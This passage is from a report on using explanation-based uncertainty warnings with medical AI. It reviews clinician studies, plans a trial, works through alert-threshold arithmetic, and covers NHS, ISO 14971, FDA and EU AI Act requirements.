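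All the clinicians treated the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison with unaided decisions. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because it was randomised, but Jabbour and colleagues report significance tests only against the unaided cases, so the 5-point gain from withholding is rather uncertain. They had also registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but replaced it with treatment and moved it to an appendix, although they report that the two followed the same trends.

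More importantly for explanation signals, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Their system hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right. No real signal separates right from wrong predictions nearly this well. In the Hanoi example, using decision margin to send half of the flags for review would still have accepted 37% of the wrong flags, and 29% of the flags sent for review would have been right. Clinicians using a real system would see more wrong advice and miss more good advice than these participants did.

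### A warning that uses attributions

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, come closest to testing a warning computed from explanations on clinicians. Their model compresses a patient's data into a few internal features and makes its prediction from those. A second network tries to rebuild the original data from the same features. If it does this badly, the patient is probably unlike those in the training data. The warning score adds up the errors in the rebuilt data, giving more weight to the variables that mattered to the prediction:

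$$U(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the rebuilt value of variable $j$ and $\omega_j$ is that variable's share of the total attribution. Suppose one variable is off by 2 and another by 1. If the first has 80% of the attribution, the score is 1.8, and if it has 20%, the score is 1.2.

The score also shows which variable is responsible for the uncertainty. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old smoker, and smoking accounted for 0.48 of a total uncertainty of 0.916. An oncologist pointed out that "smoker: yes" was too crude and that a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked. A warning like this suggests what to do next, which a plain confidence score cannot do.

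On some data, the score was little or no better at detecting wrong predictions than an ordinary measure of confidence, the entropy of the model's own probabilities. For lung cancer, the score's AUROC was 0.835, compared with 0.814 for entropy. For colorectal cancer, both had an AUROC of 0.812.

Wang and colleagues then showed nine pictures of blood cells to five medical experts. The model had classified three correctly with low uncertainty, three wrongly with high uncertainty and three wrongly with low uncertainty. For each picture, the experts saw the model's prediction and uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions.

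The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. That may be true, but in half of those 30 responses the uncertainty score was low, which supported the wrong answer. The paper does not report how many of the 12 agreements came with high scores and how many with low ones, so the experts may have disregarded warnings or sensibly followed misleading scores.

Next, the experts saw which parts of the cell had made the model uncertain. Their confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four of these responses, the experts reported more confidence in the wrong answer and said that the highlighted areas matched their own doubts about the cell. The model apparently seemed more competent to them because it was uncertain about the same areas.

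A study of five experts and nine pictures is too small to establish much. No group saw an ordinary confidence score, and the researchers recorded agreement and changes in confidence instead of final diagnoses. So it appears that nobody has yet tested whether clinicians diagnose patients better with a warning computed from explanations than with the model's confidence alone. Ud Din and colleagues searched the imaging literature up to November 2025 and found only six studies that directly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer. By their account, all six displayed explanations or changed how clinicians used them, and none reduced an explanation to a warning.

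### What clinicians say about conflicting explanations

Hagiwara and colleagues proposed warning clinicians when two explanation methods disagree. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about such disagreements. The clinicians looked at a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. For each of two patients, it listed the three main reasons for the alert according to each of two explanation methods.

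For the first patient, one method gave the highest rank to the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, and the other method left it out. For the second, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians were mostly untroubled by these differences. They regarded the alert as a reason to examine the patient, and several noted that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six indicated that an accurate prediction mattered more to them than an accurate explanation. But three worried that ambiguous reasons could cause confusion.

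Clinicians who see nothing wrong with conflicting explanations may have little reason to act on a warning based on disagreement. But every alert in the interviews was correct, so the participants never saw a conflict accompany a mistake, and they said that their tolerance depended on the predictions being accurate. They also made no decisions about patients that the researchers could score.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are generally a poor guide to how they use them. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported that explanations increased it, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered explanations useful. Of the six studies that tested safety, two found an improvement and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed, although their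 trust did not change. Another study found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation. Greater trust also helps only when the model is right.

### A trial that would answer the question

A useful trial would give clinicians the same cases and AI diagnoses and vary only the rule for when a warning appears.

| Group | Cases with a warning |
|---|---|
| No warning | None |
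| Random warning | A random 20% |
| Confidence warning | The 20% with the lowest confidence |
| Combined warning | The 20% that look worst when a program combines confidence with the explanation signal |

The main comparison is between the last two groups. Both should see the same number of warnings in the same words, because otherwise one group could do better just from having more reminders to be careful. The random group shows how much of the benefit comes from reminders alone. The developers would have to set both rules beforehand, using data from other patients, so that neither had an advantage on the trial's cases.

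The choice of cases matters a great deal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI diagnoses are wrong and each rule marks 200 cases. The confidence warning catches 50 errors and the combined warning catches 60, which would be a respectable improvement. If a warning on a wrong diagnosis raises the clinician's accuracy from 50% to 55%, about the gain that Jabbour and colleagues found from withholding, the ten extra catches produce half a correct decision per 1,000 cases. The number of readings that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ is roughly

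$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting the difference between the groups would take more than 5 million readings per group if cases were chosen randomly and overall accuracy were near 90%. It would take about 1,560 per group if the study used only the cases that produce the difference, where accuracy is 50% in one group and 55% in the other. Each group could have 130 clinicians reading 12 of these cases each, though the number needed would be higher because one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other.

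The researchers should therefore select many cases in which the two rules disagree. These must include correct diagnoses that only one rule marks, since a false alarm may make a clinician abandon good advice. The study also needs enough ordinary cases, because clinicians who kept seeing mistakes would soon stop trusting the AI. Afterwards, the researchers can weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

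The main outcome should be whether the clinician's final diagnosis is right. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting missed findings and false findings separately, which would also have revealed the side effect of deferral. Its participants were adolescents, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how clinicians behave, but its warning about the reference standard applies to any such trial. The same participants, images and AI outputs led to different conclusions when the researchers changed which answers they counted as correct. For moles, a pathologist's examination of the tissue would be a sensible standard, and for X-rays, a panel of radiologists who had not seen the AI's output.

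Asking clinicians for a diagnosis both before and after they see the AI's answer would let researchers count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance, as in the study of laryngeal disease. But committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it, so some clinicians should give only a final answer. Researchers could reasonably start with written cases, where a misleading warning can't harm a patient. If the combined warning helped there, they would still need to repeat the trial in a working hospital, where clinicians have less time for each case and may see hundreds of AI outputs between serious mistakes.

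## How should a warning be built, tested and governed?

How many alerts a hospital's staff would receive and where to set the threshold depend on its patients, its equipment and how often its model is wrong. Even after a successful trial, a hospital therefore has to work through several steps of its own to determine both. In this invented example, the software checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung.

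1. Name the hazard as an event. Here, the software reports a normal lung, a doctor accepts the report, and the patient goes home untreated.
2. Choose a signal that could detect the event in time. The decision margin is the obvious candidate, and an explanation signal has to improve on it.
3. Test both signals on local cases with reliable diagnoses.
4. Set the threshold at which an alert appears.
5. Decide who responds to an alert, how, and how quickly.
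6. Record the hazard, the test results, the threshold and every alert.
7. Review the results on a fixed date and after every software update.

An explanation signal that adds nothing to confidence in step 3 should go no further.

### How many alerts would be right?

Suppose the software reads 1,000 cases and gets 80 of them wrong. A signal with a sensitivity of 70% raises an alert for 56 of the 80 errors and misses 24. With a specificity of 80%, it raises no alert for 736 of the 920 correct outputs and a false alert for the other 184. Staff receive 240 alerts, and only 23% of them flag real errors.

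If $e$ is the model's error rate, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times e}{\text{sensitivity} \times e + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-e)}$$

The error rate has a large effect on the result, even if the signal stays equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

| Errors in 1,000 cases | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Errors missed |
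|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 140 | 60% | 90 |
| 80 | 56 | 184 | 23% | 24 |
| 20 | 14 | 196 | 7% | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 3% | 3 |

The same warning thus becomes less useful as the model improves. If the model made only 20 errors, the signal would need a specificity of about 95% for 23% of alerts to still be right. A hospital should also do this calculation separately for positive and negative outputs, because their error rates can differ greatly. In the three-site study, more than half of DenseNet-121's positive findings in Hanoi were wrong. Most alerts on those findings would be right, but with an error rate that high, repairing the model is more important than adding a warning.

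A sensitivity of 70% with a specificity of 80% is also optimistic. This combination corresponds to a failure-detection AUROC of about 0.83 if the signal's values for right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. In the three-site study, the decision margin reached only 0.61 to 0.69 for positive findings. With an AUROC of 0.65 and the same 184 false alerts, a signal would catch about 31 of the 80 errors, and 14% of its alerts would flag actual errors.

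False alerts take up time. If each review takes five minutes, 240 alerts take 20 hours, or about 21 minutes for each error caught. With 20 errors in 1,000 cases, review time rises to 75 minutes for each error caught. Seeing many false alerts can also make staff pay less attention to later ones, which is called alert fatigue. If staff dismiss half of all alerts without looking, the signal's effective sensitivity falls from 70% to 35%.

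Clinicians may also become less careful when no alert appears. Suppose that they would notice half of the 80 errors, or 40, without any warning. With alerts, they notice three quarters of the 56 errors that the signal flags (42) and still half of the other 24 (12), for a total of 54. But if the absence of an alert reassures them so much that they notice only a quarter of those 24 (6), the total is 48. The same signal then helps them notice 8 extra errors instead of 14, a loss of more than 40% of the benefit.

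### Testing the signal and setting the threshold

The local test should use consecutive cases from ordinary practice. If the hospital uses only patients who had a follow-up scan, for example, the sample will contain too many patients whose doctors were worried about them. Whoever establishes the true diagnosis should not see the AI's output or the signal. The hospital can use half of the cases to choose the threshold and the other half to measure how well it works, since a threshold usually looks best on the cases used to choose it.

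Such tests are less precise than they look. A sensitivity of 70% measured on 80 errors has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 80%. With 20 errors, the interval is about 50% to 90%.

Testing whether an explanation signal improves on confidence alone is harder still. A fair comparison gives the confidence rule and the combined rule the same number of alerts, say 240. Suppose confidence alone catches 50 of the 80 errors and the combined rule catches 56, including 10 that confidence misses, but misses 4 that confidence catches. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time, so a hospital with 1,000 labelled cases could not tell whether catching six more errors was a real improvement. Several hospitals could pool their results, but they would also have to check each site separately, because the right weight for an explanation signal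 can change sign from one hospital to the next.

The best threshold depends on what an error costs and what a review costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong, $r$ the chance that a review corrects a wrong output, $c$ the cost of a review and $v$ the value of correcting an error. An alert is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{r \times v}$$

If a review takes 5 minutes, corrects half of the errors it examines, and the hospital would spend 60 minutes of staff time to correct one error, then $p$ must exceed 5/(0.5 × 60), or about 17%. For a collapsed lung, the hospital would presumably spend far more than an hour, so the threshold would be lower.

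The 240 alerts pass this test on average, since 23% of them are right, but the less suspicious ones may not. Suppose the 100 most suspicious cases contain 40 errors and the other 140 contain 16. Only 11% of the alerts in the second group are right, which is below the 17% limit, so the hospital should raise the threshold and send only the first 100. It would catch 40 errors instead of 56, but 40% of its alerts would be right, and reviewing them would take about 8 hours instead of 20.

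### What the clinician sees

The response to a warning must fit the hazard. For example, a sudden change in attributions across a whole population needs an engineer's attention, but a doctor can't act on it when treating the next patient. Hiding the output is also risky, because clinicians in the treatment experiment omitted needed treatments when the system withheld its predictions.

Hagiwara and colleagues built a working prototype of an interface that adds information instead of hiding it. It shows the diagnosis with two numbers, a confidence score and an agreement score that measures how consistent the explanations are. A language model summarizes what the explanation methods found and suggests next steps. Prompts encourage clinicians to question the output. Clinicians can choose which explanations to see, and the settings menu contains training material on the system's intended use and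 limits.

When agreement is low, the interface can display a visual warning, prompt the clinician to reflect, or have the language model explain why the methods disagree. The melanoma case illustrates the response to high confidence with low agreement, but a designer would still have to decide what clinicians should do when confidence is low but agreement is high. The proposed cut-offs also leave scores between 0.4 and 0.5 without a label.

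Hagiwara and colleagues concede that a second score adds mental load and that clinicians might rely on the summary without looking at the explanations behind it, which would be another form of automation bias. They have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

The generated text has other weaknesses. Two heatmaps may differ only because the methods define credit differently, and a language model that receives the heatmaps has no special way of knowing why they differ. It could produce a convincing clinical explanation for a purely mathematical difference. A smooth summary could also hide the conflict that the agreement score is meant to reveal. The suggested next steps could contradict the warning, since the screen might display a warning to doubt the melanoma label and, a few lines below, a recommendation to remove the mole. It would be safer to withhold those suggestions until the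 clinician has settled on a diagnosis.

The cut-off of 0.4, which flags most images, would also have to change, or clinicians would soon learn to ignore the prompt.

### Recording explanations in NHS safety documents

Two NHS standards govern the safety of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use their products. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after launch. They predate the widespread use of AI and don't specify how to document a model's reasoning.

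Gigiu proposed the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) in November 2025 to fill this gap without creating new documents. It has five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Document | Explanation outputs that go into it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | SHAP values summarised over many patients, rankings of variables, checks for bias |
| Validation and verification | Clinical risk management file | SHAP or LIME explanations of individual cases, tests of how small changes alter the output |
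| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Heatmaps and other explanations shown to clinicians, with a review of how usable they are |
| Risk control | Clinical safety case | A summary of the findings, linked to the hazards and the remaining risks |
| Monitoring after launch | Surveillance plan and reports | Changes over time in attributions and in their stability |

The worked example is a simulated early-warning model for sepsis. The SHAP summary shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count but little on lactate and respiratory rate. The safety team suspects that the model could miss patients with unusual symptoms, and records this in the hazard log with its possible consequences and a plan to reduce the risk. The developers then add training data and retrain the model. New SHAP values are better balanced across the variables, and LIME explanations for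 individual patients look physiologically sensible. These results go into the safety case, and the surveillance plan includes regular checks for changes.

The example shows how a finding passes from one document to the next, but Gigiu gives no figures for missed sepsis before and after retraining, so it does not establish that patients are safer. A model's attributions can look balanced while it still misses the same patients. The hazard log should therefore link the suspicious ranking to a test of the suspected harm, such as the model's sensitivity in patients with high lactate and a normal white cell count.

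Gigiu treats explanations as supporting evidence to use alongside tests of performance and bias. Gigiu also asks developers to report how stable their explanations are and to store each one with the model version and data that produced it. This is useful because an investigator who reruns SHAP a year later with a different background sample may get a different explanation. Under the framework, summaries of the chain of thought count as evidence of how a language model reached its conclusion. This is harder to defend because models often kept the same answer when researchers altered their written reasoning.

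Most of these outputs describe the model as a whole, so the framework offers little help with alerts about individual patients. It calls for drift thresholds but does not specify any. An organisation could follow all five checkpoints and still not know whether to interrupt a dermatologist over an agreement score of 0.36.

### Quality gates

MQG4AI, the quality-management template from Elia and colleagues, starts from the developers' decisions instead of the safety documents. In manufacturing and software engineering, a quality gate is a point where a team checks its work against set criteria before continuing. MQG4AI has one kind of gate for each stage of a system's life, from concept through data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Within those stages, each smaller gate records a single design decision.

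Each small gate contains the information the decision depends on, the method, its known drawbacks, and the results, presented to suit different readers. It also lists the risk the decision is meant to reduce and the later decisions it affects. One gate covers the stability score for LIME and SHAP, where the risk is unfaithful explanations.

The links between gates would be useful for a warning. Suppose a developer replaces the background sample for SHAP to make it run faster. This changes the attributions and therefore the agreement scores, so a threshold that flagged 10% of patients might now flag 25%. If the gate for the background sample lists the alert threshold among the decisions it affects, the developer has a reminder to retest the threshold. The sepsis hazard in Gigiu's framework would not provide that reminder by itself.

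Elia and colleagues also want developers to share what they learn. A public version of the template would collect general knowledge about methods, and each project would copy the relevant gates into a private version and adapt them. This could save a hospital supplier from rediscovering a known flaw in an explanation method. But someone would have to maintain the public version, and a project with hundreds of gates could produce too much paperwork for people to read.

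The two proposals would work together reasonably well. MQG4AI would record why a developer chose a signal, and the ECSF would put the test results in documents that an NHS safety officer already reads. Neither comes with evidence that it prevents harm. Gigiu notes that the ECSF is untested in live NHS settings and suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, a British programme for testing how to regulate medical AI. Elia and colleagues illustrate MQG4AI with a template but do not compare projects that used it with projects that did not.

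### Reviewing a warning after launch

A hospital that checks only the cases with alerts cannot calculate how many errors the signal misses. In the original example, it would find the 56 errors among the 240 cases with alerts but not the 24 among the 760 without. It can estimate the missed errors by also checking a random sample of the cases without alerts. If it checks a quarter of them, 190 cases, and finds 6 errors, it can multiply by four to estimate 24. An estimate based on so few errors is rough, so the hospital should combine the results from several months.

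The log should record whether the clinician opened the alert and changed the diagnosis, and whether the change was right. If 56 alerts were right but clinicians corrected only three diagnoses because of them, a better signal would not help much, and the hospital should look at the wording, the timing or the workload. If clinicians also abandoned five correct diagnoses after false alerts, the warning did more harm than good.

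The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the warning off. One possible rule is to suspend it if fewer than 15% of alerts are right for three months in a row. Otherwise, an alert can remain for years because nobody is responsible for removing it, as the VA found with its thousands of decision-support rules.

### What risk-management standards ask for

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. As Elia and colleagues summarise it, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the manufacturer adds controls and assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high and further controls are impractical, the manufacturer can weigh it against the device's medical benefits.

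A warning would be a risk control under ISO 14971. The standard also requires the manufacturer to consider any new risks that a control introduces, which for a warning include alert fatigue, false reassurance and clinicians abandoning a correct diagnosis. A manufacturer could not simply add an agreement score and treat the original hazard as solved. The standard does not prescribe explanation signals, so a second reader or a plain confidence alert could serve as the control instead. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that ISO 14971 focuses on risks that lead directly to patient harm and does not fully capture risks from how clinicians and AI interact.

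### Rules in the United States

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Gigiu highlights the principles on how well clinicians and AI perform as a team, clear information for users, and monitoring models after launch. The emphasis on team performance supports testing a warning with clinicians.

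American law gives explanations a more specific role in deciding whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. An agreement score alone would not meet this condition, because it shows only how similar two explanations are. The exclusion also does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap would not exempt an X-ray classifier from device regulation.

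### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product listed in the Act's Annex I, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

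A hospital may have software in both groups. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) analysed a system that helps intensive-care coordinators decide which patients could move to another ward. It predicts each patient's remaining stay and risks of death and readmission. They were unsure whether it was a medical device, but concluded that it fell under Annex III because it helps to decide who receives a healthcare service. The duties that apply to it would therefore begin eight months before those for an X-ray classifier regulated as a device.

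The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals, which use it. These are the duties most relevant to a warning:

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from | A way to meet it without an explanation signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 | A notice on the screen |
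| Manage the system's risks (Article 9) | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 | A second reader, or an alert based on confidence |
| Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret and use its output properly (Article 13) | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 | Instructions that give its accuracy, limits and intended patients |
| Allow effective human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 | A design that lets a trained clinician understand and reject the output |
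| Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend it and report if a risk appears (Article 26) | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | Training, named staff and a reporting procedure |

The duty to tell users about AI is the only one in the table that already applies, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. It requires much less than the others. A radiologist can't learn from a notice that reads "AI-generated result" why the software flagged pneumonia or whether this result is likely to be wrong.

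Articles 13 and 14 go further, but they don't require anyone to compute attributions or turn them into alarms. Hummel and colleagues point out that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements, and that explanation methods alone cannot fulfil them. The Act also has few provisions about the clinicians who use the software, because it mainly regulates the organisations that supply and deploy it. A provider could give the hospital excellent documentation that never reaches those clinicians.

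An explanation signal can still help a provider meet these duties. If local tests show that low agreement identifies misleading heatmaps, the signal could form part of the risk controls under Article 9 and the oversight tools under Article 14. Without such tests, clinicians could infer a reliability that the signal does not measure, which would work against the aim of Article 13. The instructions would need to explain what the number means, how often its alerts are right and what the clinician should do about them.

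Technical standards may eventually make the requirements more specific. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development, so providers do not yet have an official standard for transparency or human oversight.

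The rules for existing products could affect whether manufacturers add warnings. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Adding an explanation signal to an old product after August 2028 might therefore bring the whole product under the Act, which would give the manufacturer a reason to add the signal earlier or leave it out. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

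The Digital Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. A hospital that introduces an unfamiliar number, such as an agreement score, would be wise to do more than the law requires.

In the framework, Gigiu cites Articles 61 and 62 for monitoring after launch and the handling of incidents, but those numbers come from the draft Act. In the final Act, as Elia and colleagues cite it, Article 72 covers monitoring and Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents.

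Medical devices might yet leave most of this regime. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to a different part of Annex I, where, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the AI Act would apply to them only to a limited extent. After a political agreement in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the high-risk rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) regrets this outcome, because the industry group wanted one set of requirements within medical-device law. But the Commission's proposal was still under debate in September 2026, when *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release from the German testing association TÜV-Verband, warned that it could take medical devices out of the Act.
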